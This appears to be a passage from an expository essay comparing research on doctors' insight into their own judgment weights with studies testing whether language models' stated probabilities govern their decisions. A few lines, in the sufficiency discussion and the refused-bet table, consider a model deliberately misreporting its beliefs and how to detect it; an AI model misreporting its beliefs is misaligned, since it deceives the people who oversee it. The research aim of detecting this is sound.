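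Interviews are better for finding out what students can put into words. In *Relations among Three Aspects of First-Year College Students' Epistemologies of Science*, Smith and Wenk (2006) interviewed 35 students who had just started college. They asked about the goals of science and the nature of hypotheses, had the students respond to a provocative remark about scientific truth, and had them think through a scientific controversy with very little information. Most often, the students distinguished scientists' ideas from the evidence for them but thought a theory was just a hypothesis that had passed its tests. Hardly any described a theory as a broad framework that guides scientists in forming hypotheses.

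A student's answers in the three parts of the interview tended to be about equally sophisticated, so they probably reflect a fairly coherent outlook. But Smith and Wenk scored how well students articulated the underlying concepts, so a student who investigates carefully but has never thought about the word "theory" would get a low score.

*Learning Analytics to Assess Beliefs about Science* describes an attempt to infer students' standards from how they investigate. The students used a computer simulation to find out why grackles, a kind of bird, had spread into new areas. They could run any tests they liked and revise their hypotheses. The software logged everything they did and wrote, and a second program recorded any searches they made outside the simulation.

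The researchers based what they looked for on an earlier study in which Peffer and Ramezani compared published scientists with undergraduates from other fields. The scientists were more likely to look up information as part of the investigation and to design tests that would reveal a cause. They also used more cautious words in their conclusions, such as "may" and "support".

In the new study, 71 non-science majors mostly worked like the earlier novices, and 15 biology graduates worked like the earlier experts. The 46 biology majors did little planning, like the other undergraduates, but sometimes carried out complex investigations, like the graduates. Most of the non-science majors came from a biology course that covered the nature of science, so hearing about good practice may not be enough to change how someone investigates.

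The participants also filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about science, but the researchers left out the results because the questions didn't measure the same thing consistently enough. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was only 0.45, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Logs like these are good evidence of what students do, but inferring their standards of evidence takes a further step. A biology graduate might write "may" because her supervisor always crossed out "proves". If she still writes "may" when given a result that leaves no room for doubt, the word is probably a habit of style. The groups could also have differed in how well they monitor their own thinking, which the researchers consider a possible explanation.

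### When the stated weights don't match

In the earlier example of the doctor with three cues, her weights are 40 for the test, 5 for the patient's report and 25 for the specialist's opinion, or 57%, 7% and 36% of the total. The investigator asks her to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each affected her ratings. She gives 40 points to the test, 30 to the patient's report and 30 to the specialist's opinion.

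The correlation between the two sets of weights is about 0.82, which suggests good insight, even though the weight she stated for the patient's report is four times its real influence. Her stated weights also rank some patients differently from her own ratings. She rated the patient with only a positive test at 60, and the one with only a report of symptoms and a worried specialist at 50. Her stated weights would put the second patient ahead, because 30 + 30 is more than 40.

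People often misjudge how much weight they give to different pieces of evidence. Slovic and Lichtenstein noted in 1971 that people overestimate the importance they place on minor cues and underestimate the importance they place on the few major ones. Harries describes a study from the year before in which 98% of the participants said they had used all four cues, but only 26% had. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, mention 13 professional stockbrokers whose stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their decisions.

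In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people generally can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. When asked to explain it, people offer a plausible cause that an outsider could also have offered. In one of their experiments, people chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them.

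Newell and Shanks think that these people may have been telling the truth. Shoppers usually examine such a row from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair when it is no worse, she will end up with the last pair, since the stockings are identical. She chose by quality, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

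Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is still useful. The investigator could ask another doctor, who hasn't seen the ratings, to guess how the first doctor would divide the 100 points. If he also says 40, 30 and 30, her answer may reflect what doctors in general think should matter. Harries's results suggest the same, because the GPs' stated policies were more alike than the ones they followed. But Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people's own reports predicted their behaviour better than observers could, so self-reports can't always be guesswork.

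One difficulty with all these studies is that nobody knows the judge's true weights. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, dealt with this by teaching people a set of weights and then asking for them back, a design that researchers have since adapted for language models. In their first experiment, nine students learned to price diamonds that had scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carats. After each guess, the computer showed them the true price, which it had calculated as

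200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carats + 500

plus a small random error. After 100 diamonds, the students ranked the four qualities and estimated how many times more important one was than another. Over this and a second experiment, prices calculated from the students' stated weights corresponded closely to those calculated from the true ones. John and Edwards called this strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes.

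The result may show only that the students had learned what makes a diamond expensive, which they could report without knowing how they made their own guesses. Three of the nine students stated weights that fitted their own later guesses badly. The test was also weak, since guesses based on carats alone would have had a correlation of 0.84 with the true prices.

### Recognising a policy one cannot state

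People can often recognise a face or voice that they can't describe, and Reilly and Doherty wondered if the same might be true of people's judgment policies. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, they showed each participant a collection of policies, each a set of weights inferred from someone's verdicts, and asked them to pick out their own. Participants succeeded far more often than expected by chance, and in the first study Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet when the same people stated their weights in the usual way, they did no better than participants in earlier research.

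Memory may have helped some of them. They also had to pick out the weights they had *stated*, and a few said they remembered a particular number they had given. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), by Harries and colleagues, largely avoids this problem. The participants were 32 British GPs who had judged 130 imaginary patients ten months earlier. Each doctor saw twelve bar charts, one of their own captured weights and eleven of other doctors', and chose the three that looked most familiar. Newell and Shanks report that the right chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With charts of stated weights, the figure was 50%.

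But Harries explains in her thesis how someone could pass this test without any insight. Suppose our doctor sincerely believes that her weights are 40, 30 and 30, and has to choose between these charts:

| Chart | Test | Patient's report | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 7 | 36 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 5 | 80 | 15 |

None of them matches what she believes, but A comes closest, so she picks it and happens to be right. Harries also found that the doctors who recognised their captured policies were not especially good at stating them, which is surprising if both tests measure the same self-knowledge.

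The investigator could make the test harder by adding a chart with weights of 42, 28 and 30. If the doctor is relying on her mistaken account of herself, she should choose the new chart. If she still chooses A, she knows something about her own ratings that she could not put into numbers.

The second study in the 2000 paper may explain where the stated weights come from. In it, 30 GPs saw an empty file for each patient and uncovered only the information they wanted before making a decision. The weights they had stated resembled the pattern of what they uncovered and differed from the pattern of what influenced their decisions, so they seem to have known what they looked at but not how much it affected their decisions.

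This would account for the Plymouth GPs who overstated the effect of a family history of heart disease. A doctor who always checks the family history will remember checking it. Harries suggests that doctors may instead have an ideal of how to make the decision, which shapes both what they look up and what they say. Her results fit both explanations. An investigator could test between them by having doctors look repeatedly at a cue they were trained to ignore, such as the patient's occupation, and seeing whether they start to rate it as important.

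### Whether the question was fair

Before concluding that the doctor lacks insight, the investigator should consider whether he gave her a decent chance to show it. Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for a fair test of awareness, and the 100-point question could fail all of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the 100-point question could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nothing affects the answer that didn't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good | She gives the patient's report 30 points because a good doctor listens to her patients |
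| Relevance | The question concerns only what was relevant to the behaviour | She takes "important" to mean important for detecting kidney disease, whatever she did herself |
| Immediacy | She answers at the time or as soon as possible afterwards | She answers once, after rating a hundred patients |
| Sensitivity | She has the best conditions for remembering, such as the same cues in front of her | She divides the points with no file to look at |

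Lagnado and colleagues (2006), whose work Newell and Shanks describe, tried to meet the immediacy criterion. People learned to make predictions from several cues, and after every prediction they rated how much they had relied on each one. The researchers estimated the weight of each cue from a moving window of recent predictions to follow changes as people learned. The ratings and the weights agreed well, and from fairly early on people could tell the strong cues from the weak ones.

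Asking people for ratings after every case could make them more deliberate. Lagnado and colleagues found that the ratings did not affect overall accuracy, but this is only weak evidence that people reasoned the same way, since a person might switch from a hunch to a conscious rule and get just as many answers right.

The choice of cases can also make a judge's account of her own method look less accurate than it is. Newell and Shanks give an example from Harries's work, in which a doctor treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable. This does no harm with real patients, who often have both. In a study with uncorrelated cues, many patients have only one, and the doctor may go by weight in one case and blood pressure in the next, so the regression gives each cue a moderate weight. When she says afterwards that both are very important, she seems to be exaggerating, though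 she has described her method quite well. Consistent with this, Reilly and Doherty found that stated and captured weights agreed better when the cues were correlated as they are in real life.

Rakow (2014) makes a more general criticism in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*. A study of insight compares two attempts to reconstruct the same process, one by a statistician and one by the judge. If the two reconstructions disagree, either or both might be wrong, but researchers usually assume that the judge is.

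Rakow demonstrated this with a formula that used seven cues to calculate an applicant's chance of getting a place at a university. When he analysed its output with the same linear regression that he used for human judges, only five of the cues appeared to matter. If a person had followed the formula and correctly reported using seven cues, a researcher relying on the regression would have concluded that the person overestimated the number.

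A form with 100 points also assumes that the judge has weights to report. Rakow and his colleagues offered mental health practitioners descriptions of several ways of deciding, some like drawing up a balance sheet and others like working through a trouble-shooting guide. Many chose descriptions in which what they looked at next depended on what they had just found, or in which one fact could settle the matter whatever the others were. If such a person has to divide 100 points, her answer will be misleading however well she knows herself. (Someone with no settled policy will usually fill in the form too, much as survey respondents without an opinion still tick a box.)

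Interviews may do better because people can describe their policies in their own terms. Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to ask flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of the 19, the policy they described predicted their judgments more accurately than the captured weights did.

These criticisms probably don't explain all the gaps. Harries considered and rejected two explanations for the pattern among her GPs, that it was an artefact of fitting linear equations and that the GPs had insight but could not state it. In Reilly and Doherty's two studies, captured weights predicted new verdicts better than stated weights did for almost every participant. Newell and Shanks accept that the captured policies seem to contain something people cannot communicate, though they suspect that part of the difference comes from comparing a single set of stated weights with an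 average over many verdicts.

Newell and Shanks conclude more broadly that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but worry that unwary readers will conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all. In a response to their critics, Newell and Shanks reject the assumption that all decision making is unconscious until someone proves otherwise.

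The investigator can mostly stay out of this dispute, because a commitment can be tacit without being unconscious. He wants to know whether the doctor can state her standard of evidence, and the answer may depend on how he asks. If she again gives the patient's report 30 points at the end of the day, but says with each file open that it hardly affects her, then she can state this part of her policy and the first question was a poor one. If she still overrates the report with the file open, but picks the right chart even when there is a tempting wrong one, she has some access to her policy without being able to state it. If she fails that test too, and does no better when she can describe her method in her own words, he has good grounds for calling the commitment tacit.

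## Testing whether a language model's decisions express a single belief

If a language model is asked how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, it will give a number, but that number may be unrelated to whether the model recommends testing him when asked in another conversation. The model could have learned to state risks from one kind of text and when to order tests from another, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Yamin and colleagues add that post-training could teach a model to report distorted probabilities, which would then differ from whatever governs its decisions.

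An early experiment gave some reason to doubt that a model's decisions express a single belief. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked several models to score their confidence in an answer from 0 to 100 and to give fair betting odds on it. Only GPT-4o's odds were significantly related to its scores. For most of the models, though, the odds were related to a tendency to keep the answer when asked to think again, so they weren't pure noise. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, similarly argues that confidence reports in general have more to do with how firmly a model holds to an answer than with whether the answer is right.

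It would be useful to know when a model's probability estimate can explain its decision. For example, a medical model that fails to ask patients follow-up questions might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might treat questions as a burden on the patient. Yamin and colleagues point out that a developer who could tell which was the cause would know what to fix.

### Sufficiency and guidance

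The test compares *p*, the probability of disease that a model reports for a patient, with *a*, the decision it makes about that patient in a separate context window. The investigator also needs to know the truth, *θ*, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The model never sees *θ*.

As explained earlier, the decision shouldn't help anyone who already knows the report to guess the truth:

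*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

Suppose the model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 200 patients, of whom 60 are ill, and recommends testing 100 of them. If 30 of those 100 patients and 30 of the others are ill, the model's decisions give no information about who is ill beyond the reported probability. If the numbers are 45 and 15, the model was somehow distinguishing between patients to whom it gave the same probability. The requirement that decisions add no such information is called sufficiency.

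A model that reported random numbers and also decided at random would pass, so Yamin and colleagues require the report to guide action as well. With only two options this is simple. As the reported probability rises, the model should recommend the test more often, or at least no less often. A third option complicates matters because it can gain popularity and then lose it. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model chooses action *a* when it reports *p*, and let *d*ₐ be how much more valuable that action is when the patient is ill than when he is healthy. Then for any two reports with *p* < *p*′,

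Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ

and the total must actually rise if the choices have changed. In the following example *d* is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for declining to make a diagnosis and 0 for declaring the patient healthy.

| Reported probability | Diagnoses the disease | Declines to diagnose | Declares him healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
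| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.875 |

The model declines most often in the middle, which is sensible, and the total still rises. The investigator doesn't know the real values of *d*, so he checks whether *any* values would make the total rise as it should. If none would, the number isn't guiding the model's choices.

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and guidance together are all that one can test in this way. If both hold, there could be an agent that believes the reported probabilities, chooses roughly the best option given fixed preferences, and produces exactly the same reports and decisions as the model. If either fails, no such agent is possible. The agent's choices can deviate from the best option through random slips or a habit of sticking to some default policy.

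The agent's preferences may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the file. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model wants to do whatever it does with each file, like the peculiar accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The restriction lets the investigator test the report without knowing how the model weighs missed cases against needless tests.

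But a model can pass even if its reports don't match its beliefs. Suppose a model always reports half its real degree of belief and recommends a diagnostic test when it thinks the chance of disease is at least 20%. At that threshold, it reports 10%. It passes because its reports distinguish patients just as finely as its beliefs do, and it still recommends the test only when its reports are high enough. An observer who took the reports at face value would conclude that it values finding a case nine times as much as it minds a needless test, when the real figure is four. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. They describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it.

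### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tried this on structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The heart and diabetes cases came from real records, and the children's cases came from networks of probabilities that a paediatrics expert had built. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, running each case five times.

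All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the statistical test of sufficiency. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict the true diagnosis from the model's report, then trained it again with the decision added. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The task made at least as much difference as the model. The average reduction was 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever, and in a few combinations adding the decision did not improve the predictions.

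The models did better on guidance. Choices clearly moved with the reports in nine of the sixteen combinations, and in six more the data were consistent with choices that rose or stayed level. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly broke the rule.

Rounding could explain part of the failure of sufficiency, and so could chance. A model works through the case afresh in each conversation, so it may take the swollen ankles into account when it makes the decision but not when it reports a probability. The decision would then carry information that the report lacks, even though the model withheld nothing. In that case, a single report is a noisy measurement of the belief, but the test treats it as exact.

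The models' reported probabilities were also often inconsistent with each other. Suppose a fifth of patients like this one smoke, and the model gives smokers a 50% chance of having the disease and non-smokers 10%. If it doesn't know whether a patient smokes, it should give 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Models often missed such targets by a wide margin, and those whose decisions fitted their reports well weren't necessarily more consistent. A model's decisions can fit its reports even when the reports are inconsistent, just as a doctor can be guided by her sense of the risk even if she has never made her estimates consistent with each other.

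### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that they infer from several answers. They asked nine models sixteen questions about each case. 500 cases were the kidney patients described earlier, 500 came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and 500 were social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

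Three of the questions ask how likely something is, once as a number, once on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asks for the decision, such as whether to screen a patient. The remaining twelve present four decision problems in three framings each. For example, one framing tells the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, another states that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless screening, and the third offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't. Anyone who only maximises expected points should give the same answer to all three.

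Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single degree of belief, *z*, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. For yes-or-no question *j*, they fit

logit Pr(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)). The number *α*ⱼ reflects how ready the model is to answer yes to that question, and *β*ⱼ, which must be positive, reflects how sharply its answer depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(*z*) = −*α*ⱼ / *β*ⱼ, and the value of *z* at that point is its decision threshold.

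If a question's threshold is 20% and a patient's *z* is 30%, a model with a *β* of 4 recommends screening about 90% of the time. A model with a *β* of 1 does so only about 63% of the time, although its belief and threshold are the same. Smolin and Wilder found that weak models were closer to the second pattern, with answers that rose only loosely with the belief, while strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite point.

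The equation is deliberately rigid. If the link between *z* and the answers could take any shape, one number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would not be evidence that the answers express a single belief.

They estimated the equation from some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. The most capable models had concordance scores between about 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second latent number, or letting the curve bend more freely, made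 almost no difference.

A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that the equation has never met. For this, Smolin and Wilder gave all the questions the same *α* and *β*, and put in the threshold that each question implies, *τ*ⱼ:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* × [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*ⱼ)]

They could then fit the equation to two framings or two subjects and predict the third, or do both at once. For example, an observer might learn from a model's answers about werewolves and experiments, framed as thresholds and costs, and predict which bets it would accept on kidney patients. This still worked well for the most capable models, but the predictions became a good deal less accurate for the weaker ones, so an observer needs to learn separately how a weaker model treats each kind of question.

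Sixteen questions are a lot to ask about every patient. For the best models, a single reported probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance (measured as concordance above chance) of all the other answers combined. A weak model's report achieved much less.

A report can rank patients well and still not match the decisions it ought to justify. Smolin and Wilder compared each model's fitted threshold with the one in the question. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following its instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder think these models have degrees of belief, because their answers in every framing rise and fall together, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

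The method fixes the scale of *z* by assuming that the reported number is right on average, which limits what it can establish about scale. If a model's reports were all too high by the same amount in log odds, lowering every *z* to correct them and adjusting each *α*ⱼ to compensate would leave the predicted decisions unchanged. This is the same trade-off between belief and desire. The instructed thresholds help separate the two, but only to the extent that the model follows its instructions.

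A more serious worry is that the answers might agree because they are all about the same patient. Suppose a model has one routine for reporting risks and a quite separate one for making decisions, and both respond sensibly to age and diabetes. A single number would predict the output of both, and it would really be measuring how ill the patients look. An investigator could borrow the comparison with outsiders from the research on stated weights. If DeepSeek's reports predict GPT's decisions as well as GPT's own reports do, there is no need to suppose that GPT is consulting a belief of its own. Patients whom a model misjudges would be especially informative, because if its reports and decisions share the same unusual mistake, the patient's true condition can't explain why they agree. (Smolin and Wilder did find that answers generally predict each other better when they follow the same passage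 of reasoning, which the patient's details alone can't explain.)

### A refused bet

Smolin and Wilder mention a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it at two to one. Suppose the event is that a patient has kidney disease, and the bet gains 2 points if he has it and loses 1 if he hasn't. The expected gain is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points

and the bet would be worth taking at any probability above one third. There are many possible reasons for refusing it, and most of them suggest a different check.

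| Possible explanation | What the investigator could try |
|---|---|
| The refusal was an unlucky draw, and the model would usually accept | Ask both questions many times in fresh context windows |
| The mention of points changed its estimate of the risk | Ask for the probability again in the same reply as the decision |
| Its "60%" goes with a lower degree of belief | See whether it also holds back in framings that don't involve a bet |
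| It misapplied the payoffs | Give it the probability and ask only which option is better |
| It dislikes losses, or betting on people's health | Vary the payoffs, and offer the same odds on something harmless |
| It is deliberately misreporting | Change what it could gain by misreporting, or examine its activations |
| It has no single belief about the patient | See whether one inferred number predicts its other answers |

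A dislike of losses would have to be quite strong to explain the refusal. The model would need to count a lost point as more than three times as bad as a gained point is good, since 0.6 × 2 and 0.4 × 3 both equal 1.2. One can estimate such preferences from many decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the relative weights on missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals that best explain a model's choices. They took its reported probabilities as its beliefs, and checked that other ways of asking for the probabilities gave similar results. Applied to the refused bet, though, this method would attribute the refusal to the model's preferences even if the actual cause was that "60%" meant 30%.

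The refusal also doesn't show that the model lacks a belief. Suppose it accepts this bet whenever it gives a patient a probability above about 65%, and almost never below that. Its threshold is far too high, but anyone who knows the threshold can predict what it will do.

### Models that bet against their own reports

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) studied seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked whether the models could bet sensibly. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the ideal bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever picked the wrong side.

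Pal and colleagues then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had opened after the models' training data ended. A model first gave its confidence that something would happen. The researchers then showed it the market's probability and explicitly told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If it thinks an event is 70% likely and the market puts it at 50%, it should bet that the event will happen. No model's bets matched its stated confidence more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and the GPT models' bets often matched less than half the time. Models picked much the same sides whether the researchers told them to maximise money or the logarithm of money, which calls for more cautious bets.

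Seeing the market price may have caused some of these reversals, since the price is evidence and a model might reasonably revise its opinion in response. But moving part of the way towards the market would leave the model on the same side of the price, so a sensible revision would shrink the bet without reversing it. Random variation could reverse a bet when the model's confidence is close to the price, but is a much less likely explanation when the two are far apart. Pal and colleagues report that models often bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

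The researchers also tested two other situations. In one, a model could answer a trivia question or use a search tool it knew to be reliable, with instructions to search only if unsure. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search and give way more often when its confidence is low. The researchers didn't set a confidence threshold for this, since "unsure" can mean different things. Most models showed the expected pattern only moderately, and for some combinations of model and method, confidence and searching were effectively unrelated.

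Calibration was a poor guide to which models were consistent. A well-calibrated model's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Calibration had an average correlation of only 0.17 with consistency, compared with 0.51 for performance on the task, though these figures are rough because they come from seven models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between models' reported confidence and their decisions when they could decline to answer. Their reported confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty. They lost far more than they would have by declining whenever their reported confidence was too low to justify answering.

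Smolin and Wilder's results look much more favourable, partly because they included newer models and partly because their test was less strict. Their equation allows a model to have an unusual threshold for betting as long as it applies that threshold consistently, whereas Pal and colleagues counted a bet as inconsistent if it went against the reported number. The weak models in both studies may well have behaved in the same way.

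### Finding the switch point

Another way to compare reports with decisions is to give the model the same choice at a series of thresholds. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases and a new case to classify as positive or negative. They varied the penalties for the two possible errors so that the best choice was to answer "positive" when the probability of a positive case was at least 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. If a model answers "positive" up to 30% and "negative" from 40% upwards, its revealed belief lies between 30% and 40%. If it answers "positive" at 20%, "negative" at 30% and "positive" again at 40%, no single degree of belief fits its answers.

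They asked for the reported belief under Brier's scoring rule, which has a neat connection with such choices. Write *y* for the outcome, 1 or 0, and let *ℓ*_τ be the loss from deciding at threshold *τ*, which is *τ* for a false alarm and 1 − *τ* for a missed case. Then

(*p* − *y*)² = 2 ∫₀¹ *ℓ*_τ d*τ*

The Brier penalty adds up the losses that someone would incur by using *p* at every possible threshold. A rational agent's report under this rule should therefore match its switch point.

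GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had a single switch point in every case. Without reasoning, it had one in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on how many features the table described. For Qwen 3.6 without reasoning, the figure fell from 71% with no features to about 45% with five. Reported and revealed beliefs were close for the strong reasoning models and further apart for the others. But Sun and colleagues could compare them only in cases with a single switch point, so the comparison leaves out the cases where the weakest models' decisions were least consistent.

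Because the tables determine the right probability, Sun and colleagues could also divide the penalty for a bad decision into two parts. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and the penalty is 4 for a false alarm and 6 for a missed case, so the threshold for answering "positive" is 40%. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for answering "positive" and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for answering "negative". A model that reports 45% should, given its own estimate, answer "positive", which makes the expected penalty 1 higher than necessary. Sun and colleagues call this excess the belief loss. The optimisation residual is whatever the model's actual decision adds to the belief loss or subtracts from it.

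If the model answers "negative" after all, the residual is −1, because its decision was better than its report. This happened slightly more often than chance would explain when Gemini 3.5 Flash used high reasoning on tables with five features. Its belief loss averaged 0.026 and its total loss 0.016, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible decision. The most likely explanation is that the model used a better estimate when deciding than when reporting, which would make this a small example of a commitment that shows in behaviour but not in stated beliefs.

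A positive residual can come from poor arithmetic or from a mismatch between the belief a model reports and the one it acts on. To tell which, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning it reliably chose the better option, so its remaining inconsistencies probably weren't errors in applying the costs. Without reasoning it chose the better option only 87% to 90% of the time, which suggests that it had difficulty applying the costs.

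### Training for coherent decisions

Developers can also train a model to act on the probabilities it reports. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) worked with six small models and cases from 20 datasets, on subjects such as loans, students dropping out and equipment failure. They asked each model for a probability five times and averaged the answers. They then trained the model to keep to that average when it had to make a decision, and to choose the action that average justified. They never used the true outcomes as targets, so the training didn't teach the models what to believe about any case.

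Before training, when the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same reply. Merely mentioning payoffs also shifted those probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. After the models were trained to reason step by step, the three most consistent ones misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases when the framing was familiar. Training the models to answer directly cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points.

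The two improvements carried over differently to new subjects and new framings. Models trained to answer directly applied payoffs almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but they made many more mistakes when a whole type of framing was new, such as bets for a model that had practised only on insurance and similar decisions. Their error rates on new types of framing were between 16% and 43%. New framings barely affected how steady the probability stayed, but new subjects made it shift two or three times as much. These results measure only coherence, so a model that gave every student a 5% chance of dropping out and consistently acted on it would score perfectly, whether or not that estimate was accurate.

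Such training may reveal a belief that the model already had but failed to act on, if its five reports were close together. If they were 28%, 30%, 31%, 30% and 31%, the model had an opinion and the training taught it to use that opinion. But if they were 5%, 60%, 20%, 50% and 15%, the average is still 30%, a figure the model never gave. Training it to repeat 30% and act accordingly would give it a settled belief where it had none. The larger shifts on new subjects suggest that the models learned some of their steadiness subject by subject, though they were still steadier on new subjects than before training.

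Sun and colleagues' training experiments give reason not to assume that a model has a single belief to elicit. They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways, including on a hail-forecasting task. Rewarding it only for good decisions cut its total loss by 0.184 but its belief loss by just 0.020, so its warnings improved but its reported probabilities barely did. They rewarded another version for accurate reports and for decisions that followed from them in the same conversation. It did well when it could see its reported probability while deciding. When the researchers asked for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations, the two agreed less often than before training, by 33 percentage points. The model seems to have learned to rely on the number in the conversation. This drop was specific to hail, and on an artificial task the same training increased agreement between conversations.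 Rewarding reports and decisions in separate examples was more dependable, improving both and working fairly well in either format.

An interpretationist may not mind where the belief came from. On that view, the model has the belief if attributing it now predicts what the model does, including on subjects outside its training. But this doesn't show what the model was relying on *before* the training. Suppose the doctor used to go by feel and, if pressed, wrote down a number that she then ignored. After a course in medical decision-making, she writes down a number for every patient and works out whether the test is worthwhile. If she still tests mostly the same people, the course has probably helped her express something she already had. If she tests quite different people, she has learned a new way of judging them, and she may go back to judging by feel when she is too busy to do the sums.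 An investigator can make this comparison directly with a language model by keeping a copy from before the training and giving both versions the same patients.

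## Finding out what a language model treats as evidence

A model that acts on a single degree of belief may still have reached it for poor reasons. Suppose a user asks whether the artificial sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and a search tool returns one page where the answer is yes and another where it is no. An investigator can find out what determines the model's answer much as he did with the doctor's files, by keeping the question fixed, changing one feature of a page at a time, and seeing how often the answer changes. The feature might be the named source, a list of references, the tone, or how closely the text matches the question.

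The investigator should use a fresh context window each time and show every pair of pages in both orders, because models tend to favour a page for its position.

### Relevance and style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early version of this experiment with real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether electric cars are really green, and used Google to find pages on each side. For LLaMA-2, one of the five models they tested, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They showed the model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only the information in the text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the percentage of these pairings in which the model gives the answer that paragraph supports.

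Suppose a page that calls aspartame harmful is paired with each of ten opposing pages, once in each order, and wins 8 of the 20 contests. After the investigator adds scientific references, it wins 9. Any change to the page might have had the same effect, so Wan and colleagues compared every edit with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. If the page also wins 9 contests with that line, the references had no more effect than the added line.

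Compared with the control, adding references or making the tone more objective either had no effect or made pages do slightly worse. Pages did much better when they opened with a sentence saying they were about the question. Among the unedited pages, those closest in meaning to the question also won more often, except with GPT-4.

A model told to answer from the text may look for the passage that answers most directly, without taking relevance as a sign of truth. Another language model made the edits, and its technical rewrites may have made the conclusions harder to find. The models tested are now several generations old, so newer ones may respond differently to references.

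### Who says it

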